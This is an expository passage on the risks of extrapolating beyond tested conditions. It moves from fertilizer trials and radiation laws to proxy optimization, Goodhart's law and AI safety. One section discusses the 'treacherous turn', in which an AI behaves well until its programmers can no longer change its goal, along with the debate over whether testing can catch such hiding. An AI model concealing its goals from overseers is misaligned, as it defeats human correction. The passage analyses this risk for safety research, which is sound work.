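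Testing the parts of the mechanism separately can provide numerical estimates. In the invented wheat field, x kg of fertilizer adds 0.05x tonnes to the yield and removes 0.0001x² tonnes. Suppose greenhouse experiments measure the benefit on propped-up plants and the harm on unsupported ones, both to within 10% and at doses up to the equivalent of 500 kg. Nobody has grown a field with more than 100 kg, but the agronomists can now combine the two results to estimate yields at higher doses.

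| Dose (kg per hectare) | Benefit (tonnes) | Harm (tonnes) | Possible gain (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 11.3 to 13.8 | 5.6 to 6.9 | 4.4 to 8.1 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 22.5 to 27.5 | 22.5 to 27.5 | −5 to 5 | 0 |

The estimate for 500 kg is poor because it is a small difference between two large numbers. It is still good enough to reject the 20 tonnes that the straight line predicts, and to show that 250 kg gives more than the 4 tonnes from 100 kg.

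The calculation assumes that the two effects add up in a real field and that there is no third effect. If heavy doses also killed useful soil organisms that were absent from the greenhouse, the agronomists would overestimate the yield and have no sign of the error. The rocket calculation has the same weakness in principle, but people have launched many rockets and know what the parts are.

### The extrapolator's circle

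Critics of animal experiments object to this kind of reasoning. They argue that one can only know a mechanism works the same way in the target as in the model by studying it in the target, and then the model is no longer needed. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle and tries to solve it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that come from mould. They caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who have eaten them also get more liver cancer, but many of these people carry hepatitis B, which causes it too. Since testing aflatoxins on people would be unethical, researchers needed to know whether humans respond more like rats or mice.

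Steel answers this objection by arguing that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. The researcher first works out the whole mechanism in the animal, then compares the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. The most useful stage to compare is a late one that every effect must pass through, because any earlier difference that mattered would show up there. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes how this worked for aflatoxins. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same type of mutation as rats given the poison. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the full path to cancer in humans.

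Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this helps less with planning. People had already eaten aflatoxin, so researchers could compare the traces it left. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would also reduce it in a region where nobody has a net. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. No survey of existing behaviour can show what people will do with nets they don't have. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use the nets. This avoids the circle, because neither the tests nor the residents' answers would be enough on their own to reveal the programme's effect. However, people may mispredict or misreport their own behaviour.

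No field has received a dose of 500 kg, so there are no traces to compare, as in the region without nets. The agronomists can still test single stages, for example by checking whether a few heavily fertilized plants stay upright in wind.

Steel's formal result also establishes less than a planner needs. It concerns whether X makes a difference to Y in the target. Around 500 kg, changing the dose does change the yield, but the planning program was wrong about how much. The aflatoxin studies do hint at the size of an effect, since human cells formed more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for humans. But as Trott notes, this compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and that alone might explain the difference.

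### Conservation and symmetry

Conservation laws have held in so many systems that people can apply them to systems nobody has tested. A hectare in southern England receives roughly 36,000 gigajoules of sunlight a year, and a tonne of grain stores about 17. By conservation of energy, no fertilizer can raise the annual yield above about 2,000 tonnes. This rules out the most extreme curves that match the trial up to 100 kg. Plants like wheat can store at most about 5% of the sunlight's energy, which lowers the limit to about 100 tonnes. The planner's 20 tonnes is far below both limits, so neither rules it out.

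Symmetries can do more. A symmetry is a change that leaves a law as it was, and one of them let physicists extrapolate the radiation of hot objects long before they understood it. In 1893 the physicist Wilhelm Wien showed from thermodynamics and the Doppler effect that the energy density of this radiation at frequency ν and temperature T must have the form

u(ν, T) = ν³ f(ν/T),

where f is an unknown function. Doubling both the frequency and the temperature leaves f unchanged and multiplies u by 8. Anyone who measures the whole spectrum at one temperature therefore knows it at every other. Adding up all frequencies also gives a total proportional to T⁴, which Josef Stefan had found by experiment in 1879 and combined with laboratory measurements to estimate the temperature of the Sun's surface. The result was about 5,700 K, close to the modern value of 5,772 K.

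Wien's argument does not determine f. In 1900 physicists had three candidates for it, two of which work in only part of the spectrum and fail badly elsewhere.

### Thermal radiation and black holes

Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, sets out the three formulas. Let h be Planck's constant, k Boltzmann's constant, c the speed of light and x = hν/kT. Then

Wien: u = (8πhν³/c³) e⁻ˣ

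Rayleigh-Jeans: u = (8πν²/c³) kT

Planck: u = (8πhν³/c³) / (eˣ − 1).

Planck's is the correct one. Dividing it by the Rayleigh-Jeans formula gives x/(eˣ − 1), and dividing it by Wien's gives 1/(1 − e⁻ˣ). For an object at 27 °C the results are:

| x | Wavelength (thousandths of a millimetre) | Correct value ÷ Rayleigh-Jeans | Correct value ÷ Wien |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 480 | 0.95 | 10.5 |
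| 1 | 48 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.00045 | 1.00005 |

At long wavelengths the Rayleigh-Jeans law is nearly right. At the shortest wavelength in the table it predicts about 2,200 times too much radiation.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has so far held up under a much longer extrapolation. A common measure of the strength of gravity is GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of a body and r the distance from its centre. It is about two millionths at the Sun's surface and, according to *Gravitational Waves Notes, Issue #4* (2010), about a hundred-millionth at the Earth's orbit. Near merging black holes it is between 0.1 and 1. For most of the theory's history, nearly all the precise tests were done in weak gravity. *Two approaches to testing general relativity in the strong-field regime* (2009) notes that the usual framework for describing deviations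 from the theory is not valid in strong gravity, and that physicists had very few constraints on what those deviations might be.

In September 2015, detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from two merging black holes that had reached about half the speed of light. *Tests of general relativity with GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) found no significant evidence against general relativity, although some of its limits allowed deviations as large as the predicted effects. *GWTC-5.0* (LIGO Scientific Collaboration, Virgo Collaboration and KAGRA Collaboration, 2026) tested the theory on a catalogue of 168 events and again found no evidence of physics beyond it. The limits on deviations in individual terms of the predicted signal range from about 0.04% to 80%, so parts of the prediction remain loosely tested. In one analysis of how the merged black holes settle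 down, the value general relativity predicts lies in the tail of the combined result, possibly because there are still few suitable events.

### What could have told them apart

Good agreement inside the tested range would not have been enough, as Wien's formula shows. It matched measurements very well at short wavelengths, but Rayleigh (1900), in *Remarks upon the law of complete radiation*, doubted it at long ones because it implies that radiation of a given wavelength approaches a ceiling as the temperature rises. By the formula, an object at 1,000 K would already give off 79% of the most 0.06 mm radiation it could give off at any temperature. Within months, measurements in Berlin confirmed that the formula fails at long wavelengths.

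Rayleigh's formula assumes equipartition, meaning that every mode of vibration has the same average energy, kT. The number of modes grows with the square of the frequency, so the formula assigns ever more energy to higher frequencies. The total is therefore infinite, but Stefan had measured a finite one.

The premise had already failed elsewhere. For a gas whose molecules have two atoms, equipartition predicts a heat capacity of 7R/2 per mole, where R is the gas constant, but the measured value was about 5R/2. The missing R is the share equipartition assigns to the vibration of the two atoms along the line between them, which has a high frequency. In a lecture given weeks before Rayleigh's paper appeared, Kelvin (1901) called equipartition one of two clouds over the physics of heat and light. Rayleigh wrote that it "fails in general" but might hold for "the graver modes", those of low frequency,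 and he added an exponential factor to suppress the rest. According to Montambaux, Planck was trying to account for the new measurements at low frequencies. Physics World's *Max Planck the reluctant revolutionary* calls the textbook story that equipartition's failure at high frequencies drove him to quantum theory "a myth".

The premises of general relativity were much better supported. In 1971, the mathematician David Lovelock proved that Einstein's equations are the only possibility, apart from the values of two constants, if spacetime has four dimensions, its geometry alone carries gravity, and the equations conserve energy locally and contain no derivatives beyond the second. Neither constant can be adjusted for strong gravity alone, so weak-field measurements determine the predictions for black holes. These assumptions restrict the possible theories as severely as assuming a straight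 line restricts the possible dose curves, but physicists could test several of the assumptions about gravity independently.

They could not test all of them. Yunes, Yagi and Pretorius (2016), in *Theoretical Physics Implications of the Binary Black-Hole Mergers GW150914 and GW151226*, list rival theories and the principle each one breaks. Some contain an extra field that can switch on suddenly when very dense objects come close together, much like a dose curve that departs from the trial's only above 100 kg. Yunes, Yagi and Pretorius also complain of a "woeful lack of understanding" of how gravity might differ from Einstein's theory in a merger. Before 2015, physicists had good reason to expect Einstein's theory to hold there, but they could not be certain.

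An infinite prediction shows that a theory fails, but not how far from the infinity the errors begin. General relativity also predicts infinities, at the centres of black holes, and these did not spoil its predictions for the region outside. Physicists estimate that quantum effects change gravity at a distance r by a fraction of roughly (ℓ/r)², where ℓ is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Just outside a black hole of 30 solar masses, about 90 km from its centre, that fraction is less than 10⁻⁷⁹. Classical physics offers no such estimate for radiation, so the infinite total showed that the Rayleigh-Jeans law had to fail but not at which frequencies. Frequency, temperature, k and c cannot be combined into a pure number, so without h the theory has no scale for judging whether a frequency is high.

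These checks would have separated the two cases in 1900 or 2015, but a theory can pass them and still fail. By 1850 Newtonian mechanics had passed many tests, and nothing in the theory implied a speed at which its formula for kinetic energy would stop working. Yet the formula gives values that are far too low near the speed of light. Newton's law of gravity also failed, despite a strong argument for it. Norton describes how Newton showed that if the force on a planet varies as 1/rⁿ, a nearly circular orbit slowly rotates unless n = 2. The planets' orbits seemed fixed, so n had to be 2. The deduction is valid, but all the risk lies in assuming that the force has this form. In 1859 astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and general relativity later explained why.

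### Approving an extreme and ruling one out

Ruling out an extreme takes much less knowledge than approving it. One known harm that grows faster than the benefit is enough to reject 500 kg, even if the agronomists have measured that harm only roughly. Similarly, there is enough reason to distrust a formula if one of its premises has already failed in a similar case, as equipartition had for fast vibrations. To approve 500 kg, the agronomists would have to know about everything that matters at that dose. This was easier for black holes, because in Einstein's theory mass, spin and electric charge describe one completely. A wheat field is affected by soil, fungi, insects and weather, and no theory lists everything in it that a heavy dose might affect.

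The best basis for trusting a prediction in advance is therefore a quantitative theory with independently tested premises, together with an estimate showing that whatever the theory leaves out is small at the extreme. Few relations outside physics come close to meeting this standard. The next best basis is tests of the parts at the extreme values, as in the greenhouse, together with evidence about how the parts combine. Conservation laws give reliable limits, though often very wide ones. A qualitative account of the mechanism usually supports only a prediction of the effect's direction, and sometimes only the claim that there is some effect. A good fit and a simple formula, which were all the planner had for the straight line, justify almost no trust in its predictions at five times the highest tested dose.

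## How optimization reaches untested conditions

The planning program chose 500 kg of fertilizer per hectare because that dose had the highest predicted yield of any it could recommend. Its choice did not increase the yield, whereas a dose chosen at random between 0 and 500 kg would have increased it by 4.17 tonnes on average.

Ordinary changes of setting, such as a drought or a move to another farm, happen for reasons unrelated to the formula. They may make its predictions wrong, but there is no particular reason for the errors to be largest where the predictions are highest. An optimizer, by contrast, picks the options that the formula scores highest. Some options score highly because they are good and others because the formula overrates them, and a wider search finds more of both.

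### Picking out a single error

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability distribution over states of the world and a power k, and returns a new distribution. When k is 0, the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the average value of the target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where the target is close to its maximum. One such rule multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × target) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

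In one of the paper's examples, an AI system controls two railway switches. People value the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9, and the two states in which only one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4. If both turn, they collide, which people value at 0. The system's proxy matches these values except that it gives the collision a value of 1. If all four states start out equally likely, the rule above gives these results:

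| Power k | Probability of a collision | Average value to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 |

With more switches, an error like this becomes much harder to find by testing. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. If the proxy overrates only one of them, a test of 1,000 random settings has a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a powerful enough optimizer will select it.

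Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can make optimization end in the worst state. This doesn't show that training tends to produce such proxies. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, says that the results only concern whether catastrophic proxies exist, and that some of the constructions look unnatural.

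*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimizing a flawed objective is worse than acting at random. It compares a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want, like the lottery over doses, with a capable agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. The paper assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless, so the capable agent usually reaches one of those, while the ignorant policy leaves things roughly as they were. For example, a coding agent that acts at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. Under these conditions, the agent's competence makes it dangerous, and a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of information about what people want. This result depends heavily on the assumption about outcomes,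 which is more plausible for an agent that can rearrange a whole society than for one that sets fertilizer doses.

### A strong correlation inside a boundary

A proxy can also fail at its maximum without any error in the data or any change in how the system works. In an example from Scott Garrabrant, U and V are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only points with U² + V² ≤ 25 can exist, so the possible points fill a circle of radius 5.

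For most values of U, the average V is very close to 0.8U. This trend line meets the circle U² + V² = 25 at U = 5/√1.64 ≈ 3.9. Beyond that point, V cannot exceed √(25 − U²), which is less than 0.8U. At U = 5, the largest value the proxy can take, V must be 0.

| U | Trend (0.8U) | Largest possible V | Average V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 3.7 | 2.96 | 3.36 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
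| 4.5 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one point in 80,000 has a U above 3.9, so a sample of 10,000 points would probably contain none. A statistician with that sample would find a correlation of 0.8 and no sign of a boundary.

How soon the boundary matters depends on how the optimizer searches. If it draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U, more draws at first raise V too, up to an average of about 2.7. After that, V would fall slowly, because only about one point in 45 trillion has a U above 4.9. An optimizer that can construct the point it wants, as the planning program could name any dose, goes straight to U = 5. The same proxy could therefore work for years while people pick the best of a few thousand candidates, then fail as soon as someone designs a candidate to maximize it.

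The circle is an assumption. Without it, a higher U would always mean a higher V on average. But limits on what is possible are common, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the trend between U and V.

### Features the proxy leaves out

When resources are limited, optimizing a proxy can push the features it omits to an extreme. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features that people care about, such as health or leisure. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and increasing any feature uses up some of a shared budget. The goal V rises with every feature. The proxy U rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one. They prove that if an optimizer maximizes U and the state of the world settles down, every feature that U leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value.

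To prove this by contradiction, suppose the state has settled while a feature not included in U is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly doesn't change U, but it frees some of the budget. The optimizer can use the freed budget to increase a feature that U does include, which raises U. U was therefore not at its maximum, so the state had not settled.

One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value to people, V, is the sum of these four quantities, none of which can fall below 0, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, which gives V its highest possible value, 20. If the designers maximize only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, those two each rise to about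 7.1, the other two fall to 0, and V drops to about 14.1.

The theorem shows how optimization can change conditions that the proxy omits. For example, an experimenter may have varied revenue widely while the community's well-being stayed near its usual level. The optimizer then takes well-being to an untested level because the resources that support it can also be used to raise revenue.

Several of the theorem's assumptions are questionable. It assumes that the optimizer can lower every feature the proxy doesn't mention, and that doing so frees something the optimizer can use. But a dairy that maximizes milk has no reason to let its cows fall ill, even if its proxy never mentions their health, because sick cows give less milk. The proxy must also keep rising however high its features go, so the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that stops rewarding revenue above some target. The theorem also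 describes only where optimization ends, which may be a long way off.

The theorem also does not imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this state "may not even be suboptimal", since people may care so little about an unmentioned feature that the best state also has it at its minimum. They therefore prove a second theorem, using a condition called compactness. It requires that for any level of V, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or has V below that level. If this holds, maximizing the proxy drives V below any given level, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

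### When leaving something out does harm

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose people care about happiness x and beauty y, so V = x + y. Neither can be negative, and the affordable states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y = log₂10 ≈ 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. By the first theorem, y falls to 0. Then 2ˣ = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. A society that starts at (3, 3), with a total of 6, suffers a serious loss, but one that starts at (2, 2), with a total of 4, ends up slightly better off.

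Compactness holds in this example for both starting points, so it is too weak to distinguish them. The second theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall low enough, and here y can't fall below 0. Compactness is also too strong, because it fails for any V that has a lower limit. For example, V = 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) ranks all states exactly as x + y does, and maximizing x leads to the same corner, but compactness fails because this V can't fall below 0. Whether compactness holds can therefore depend on the scale used for the goal, even when the ranking of states stays the same.

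Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in any state that maximizes V, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy never reaches a state that maximizes V. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

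Neth thinks Actual Balance is often plausible. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications may gain at first, but if the significance of its papers fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. Once we accept the first theorem, though, Actual Balance comes close to stating the conclusion. People can use it to investigate a particular proxy by asking whether the proxy ignores something we now have whose loss would leave us worse off, whatever we got in exchange.

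The harm can also appear late, as it could if the optimizer in the example started from (3, 3) and lowered y only when it had to.

| x | y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first steps use spare resources and take the total almost to its maximum. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x then reduces y by two units. Starting from (2, 2), the optimizer would raise the total from 4 to 6 before lowering it to 4.25, so comparing only the first and last states would hide most of the damage. Neth points out that the theorems don't show how quickly this happens.

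Including every feature in the proxy helps, but it may not be enough. If the proxy is ax + y, it is highest where 2ˣ = 20a/(1 + a) and 2ʸ = 20/(1 + a), as long as a is between 1 and 19. With a = 3, the optimizer stops at a total of 6.23, which is higher than the starting total of 6 at (3, 3). With a = 4 it only matches the starting total, and with a = 19 it lets beauty fall to 0 even though the proxy includes it. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that a proxy that rises with every feature can still lead to any state in which no feature can increase without another falling, including the worst such state, which here is one of the two corners. In this example, a designer who knew the right weights to within a factor of three would still end up with a higher total than at the start.

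### Acting on a model can change its context

Optimization can also carry a relation outside the conditions in which it was tested without taking any of the relation's variables to an extreme. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, call everything a model leaves out its context, and collect cases in which a change of context made a good model wrong. In one case, penicillin at first reliably killed staphylococcus bacteria, but when mass production made the drug common, resistant strains spread and it became much less effective. The model of penicillin as a cure left out the share of resistant bacteria, and acting on the model increased that share.

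Cod fishing off Newfoundland and Labrador went wrong in a similar way. Scientists estimated the number of fish from the catch per unit of fishing effort, using

catch per unit of effort = q × fish,

where q was supposed to be constant. The formula was accurate from 1962 to 1974. Then boats acquired better technology, crews learned more about the area, and the shrinking population gathered in dense pockets, so the remaining cod became easier to catch. If the population halves while q doubles, the catch per unit of effort stays the same and the formula shows no decline at all. Two scientific surveys gave much lower numbers, but officials averaged them with the estimates from the formula and still set the limits too high. The fishery collapsed in 1992, and the population fell to less than 1% of its original size. At least one of the changes in q, the thinning of the cod, came partly from the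 fishing that those limits allowed.

More data would not necessarily have revealed such a change sooner. Suppose a quantity has averaged 0 over a million measurements and its true mean then jumps to 1. The average of all the data needs another million measurements to reach 0.5. An average of only the last 100 measurements reflects the new mean after 100 more, but it stays noisy however long the world remains stable. Kummerfeld and Danks prove that, outside special cases, no statistical estimator can both converge on the truth in a stable world and guarantee some chance of detecting a change within a fixed amount of new data, however long the earlier record.

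### Two barrels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, applied this kind of worry to testing AI systems. *Context disaster*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it with two barrels. Random draws from barrel A support a statistical guarantee about further draws from barrel A but not about draws from barrel B, though they may still be informative about B if the barrels are similar. Tests of a weak AI are like draws from barrel A, and its behaviour once it is much more capable is like draws from barrel B.

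The simplest reason the entry gives to expect the barrels to differ is that a more capable system has more options. While it is weak, an AI that maximizes the number of smiles can do no better than perform its tasks well and please its users. Later it could pursue the same goal by giving people heroin, and later still by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. If not running the AI has a value of zero to people, Yudkowsky's condition for trouble is that the option with the highest U has V > 0 in the narrow set of options and V < 0 in the wider one.

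The planning program meets a mild version of this condition. If its designers had raised the ceiling on the dose in steps, they would have seen these results:

| Ceiling (kg) | Predicted gain (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 200 | 8 | 6 |
| 250 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 |

Up to 250 kg, the harvest improved each time the program had more freedom. Anyone who looked only at harvests would have seen four successes in a row, even as the gap between predicted and actual harvests grew from zero to 3.75 tonnes. Widening the program's options gradually can therefore give a warning, if someone is measuring the goal itself.

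Arbital's second reason involves no such warning. A system that understands its programmers may realize that they would change its goal if they saw what it was, and behave well until they can no longer change it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The entry also lists a third, looser group of cases, in which much more computation makes part of the system behave in a new way.

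### Whether this is only the problem of induction

David Hume argued that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, suggests that the treacherous turn is Hume's argument applied only to AI. Danaher is criticizing Bostrom, but the objection applies equally to Yudkowsky's version. If an AI that passes every test may only be pretending to be safe, then no amount of testing can reassure anyone. By the same reasoning, an existing system such as a self-driving car might already be hiding its abilities. Danaher compares this to a defence of belief in God which holds that any apparent evil may serve some good that humans cannot understand.

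Danaher offers two opposite conclusions without choosing between them. The idea may be absurd, in which case people should keep trusting careful tests, as they do with other technology. Or it may be right, in which case they should worry far more than Bostrom does and stop AI research altogether.

Yudkowsky replies that the doubt rests on "substantive reasons, not merely generically skeptical reasons". This is correct for doubts about wider options, and changing the ceiling shows why. Hume's doubt applies to every prediction, including next year's yield at 80 kg, but the doubt about the planning program disappears when the ceiling is 100 kg and returns when it is 500 kg. The doubt about the program depends on a known difference between the test and the use, and on the program's known tendency to move to wherever the formula is highest. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that the mass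 of an electron changed on 1 January 2017, Arbital's example of a difference that doesn't matter. Kummerfeld and Danks also accept that all learning must assume some regularity, but they assume only that the world doesn't change too much or too often. The fishery scientists could have doubted that q was constant without any general scepticism, since they could see the new boats.

The reply is weaker for deception. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a stranger who is due to give you a billion dollars tomorrow, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Getting five-dollar bills from him today doesn't change the odds that he is honest, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest person would. The fertilizer trial likewise didn't change the relative odds of dose curves that agree up to 100 kg. This is a reason to discount only tests that a con man would pass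 just as easily, and people apply it to business partners without becoming sceptical about everything. But it does not show that the stranger is probably a con man. Danaher is right to ask how likely a possibility must be before it should guide decisions, and the argument about likelihoods does not provide that threshold.

Testing is still useful even if an unsafe system might be able to hide that it is unsafe. Suppose developers think a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of being unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and a 2% chance of being unsafe and able to hide it. If it passes every test, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to 2/92, or about 2.2%. More tests of the same kind would not lower that chance further, so the developers would need other evidence. Yudkowsky suggests a permanent record of the system's reasoning that begins before it first thinks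 of hiding anything.

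## Regime breakdown and mistaken causal structure

The planning program that recommended 500 kg of fertilizer pushed a real cause of yield too far. This is regime breakdown, in which a relation fails because a variable has moved to values where a different dependence applies. In mistaken causal structure, the proxy never influenced the goal in the way people assumed. For example, a program that dyed the leaves green would fail because greenness never affected yield.

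### Four types of failure

Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart failures separates regime breakdown from mistaken causal structure and adds two other types. *New paper* (2018), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates all four with examples about height and basketball.

| Type | Why the proxy U fails to deliver the goal V | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Picking a high U also picks cases in which U overstates V | Height helps, but the best player was only 6′3″, and a random 7-footer would probably play worse |
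| Extremal | Cases with an extreme U may differ from those in which people observed the relation | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | U and V are correlated, but raising U does not raise V | Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

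Regressional failure is the mildest kind. Suppose a proxy U equals the goal V plus noise X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Then the average V at any given U is half of U, and the option with the highest U still has the highest expected V. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is not Goodhart's law, since the relation between proxy and goal holds as well at the top of the range as anywhere else.

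The causal example reverses the roles, making height the goal and skill the proxy. Height influences skill, but not the reverse. A scout who looks for tall players is relying on a real influence, which fails only at some extreme height below 8′11″. Someone who practises to grow taller gains no height, whether they practise for a month or ten years. Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and a healthy person of the same height might have played better, so his example does not separate the effect of extreme height from that of the disorder.

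Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type further. In what they call model insufficiency, people fit too simple a relation, omitting terms that are small in the range they observed but large elsewhere. The agronomists' straight line for wheat is an example. In a change of regime, people may have exactly the right relation for the range they observed, but a different one applies past some boundary. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

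A second invented field shows the difference. Here each kilogram of fertilizer adds 0.04 tonnes of grain, and also 0.1 cm to stalks that would otherwise be 80 cm tall. Stalks stay upright up to 100 cm, and each further centimetre costs 0.6 tonnes because more of the crop falls over. The gain in yield is then

y = 0.04x for doses up to 200 kg,

y = 0.04x − 0.06(x − 200) for higher doses.

Yield in this field peaks at 8 tonnes and falls to 2 tonnes at 500 kg. Unlike in the original field, the line fits perfectly up to 200 kg, so a trial that stopped at 100 kg would not reveal the later failure, however many plots it had. Both fields are cases of regime breakdown because the line predicts yield well in the range the agronomists tested but fails at 500 kg.

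### The first small intervention

Let r(u) be the goal value that people predict when the proxy is at u, and m(u) the average goal value that results when someone sets the proxy to u. In regime breakdown, m and r roughly agree throughout the tested range but diverge somewhere beyond it. With a mistaken causal structure, they already disagree at proxy values that people have often observed. One can therefore distinguish the two by changing the proxy slightly within the tested range and checking whether the goal changes as predicted.

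Suppose the leaves in the original trial became one point greener for every 10 kg of fertilizer, so that each point of greenness went with 0.4 tonnes of grain.

| Intervention | Predicted gain (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dye leaves 1 point greener | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dye leaves 10 points greener | 4 | 0 |
| Dye leaves 50 points greener | 20 | 0 |
| Add 10 kg of fertilizer | 0.4 | 0.49 |
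| Add 100 kg of fertilizer | 4 | 4 |
| Add 500 kg of fertilizer | 20 | 0 |

Someone who tried only the largest changes would see the same 20-tonne error twice and could not tell the two failures apart.

In the trial data, yield rises with both greenness and fertilizer dose, so a graph of that data would not distinguish mistaken causal structure from regime breakdown. A graph of yields after interventions does, because the points for dye lie on a flat line from the start, while those for fertilizer follow the old trend and then bend away from it. AI researchers look for the same bend in curves from training runs.

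A graph of crop yield against greenness can mislead if the optimizer changes methods. Suppose a program has to maximize greenness, and uses fertilizer until it reaches a legal limit of 100 kg, then switches to dye. Yield rises over the first 10 points of greenness and then levels off, much as it would if fertilizer had stopped working. Dyeing a few unfertilized plots would show that dye raises greenness without raising yield.

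The intervention should stay inside the tested range, but it doesn't have to be tiny. If the yields of similar plots have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4 tonnes predicted from one extra point of greenness requires about 100 dyed plots and 100 undyed ones. If the leaves are dyed 5 points greener, the predicted difference is 2 tonnes, and the same chance of detecting it requires about five of each.

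Selecting among existing cases instead of intervening avoids causal failure but not regime breakdown. A buyer who picks the greenest plots in the trial, with no dye involved, will get plots with high yields. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve their causal type for interventions, and point out that if people only select, the same wrong diagram can lead to regressional or extremal failure instead. Regime breakdown doesn't depend on intervention, since a field that already receives 500 kg is as bad as one that someone has just given 500 kg. In Garrabrant's example of a circle of possible points, V likewise falls to zero at the highest U without any intervention.

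### Arrows that do nothing at normal values

Suppose a thin coat of dye has no effect on wheat, but a thick one blocks sunlight and kills it. Whether a causal diagram has an arrow from dye to yield then depends on how arrows are defined. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) draws an arrow from X to Y if the function that determines Y varies with X at all, so there is an arrow from dye to yield. The paper also defines a "descriptive" diagram for each context, which keeps only the arrows that make a difference over the values seen in that context. In a context with only thin coats, this diagram has no arrow from dye to yield.

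Rabel and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends on temperature only above freezing. Winter data contain no temperatures that high, so the arrow from temperature to the outcome disappears from the descriptive diagram, although the function is the same all year. Causal mechanisms often seem to change in droughts and other extreme events, and Rabel and colleagues suggest this may be because the data cover a different part of the same mechanism.

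*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such cases exactly. An arrow from A to B is inactive in a context if, with B's other causes held fixed, B stays the same for every value of A that can occur there. In the second field, the arrow from stalk height to yield is inactive at doses up to 200 kg, because no stalk exceeds 100 cm at those doses.

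A failed small intervention therefore does not prove that the proxy can never affect the goal, since on Woodward's account a cause need only make a difference in some circumstances. Petrol in the tank is a cause of a car's starting even though it makes no difference when the battery is dead. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, goes further and constructs a cause that no experiment on the observed variables can reveal. In certain cases, switching on x lowers the probability of an outcome from 80% to 65% if a hidden factor is present, and raises it to 90% if the factor is absent. The factor is present 40% of the time, so the average with x on is

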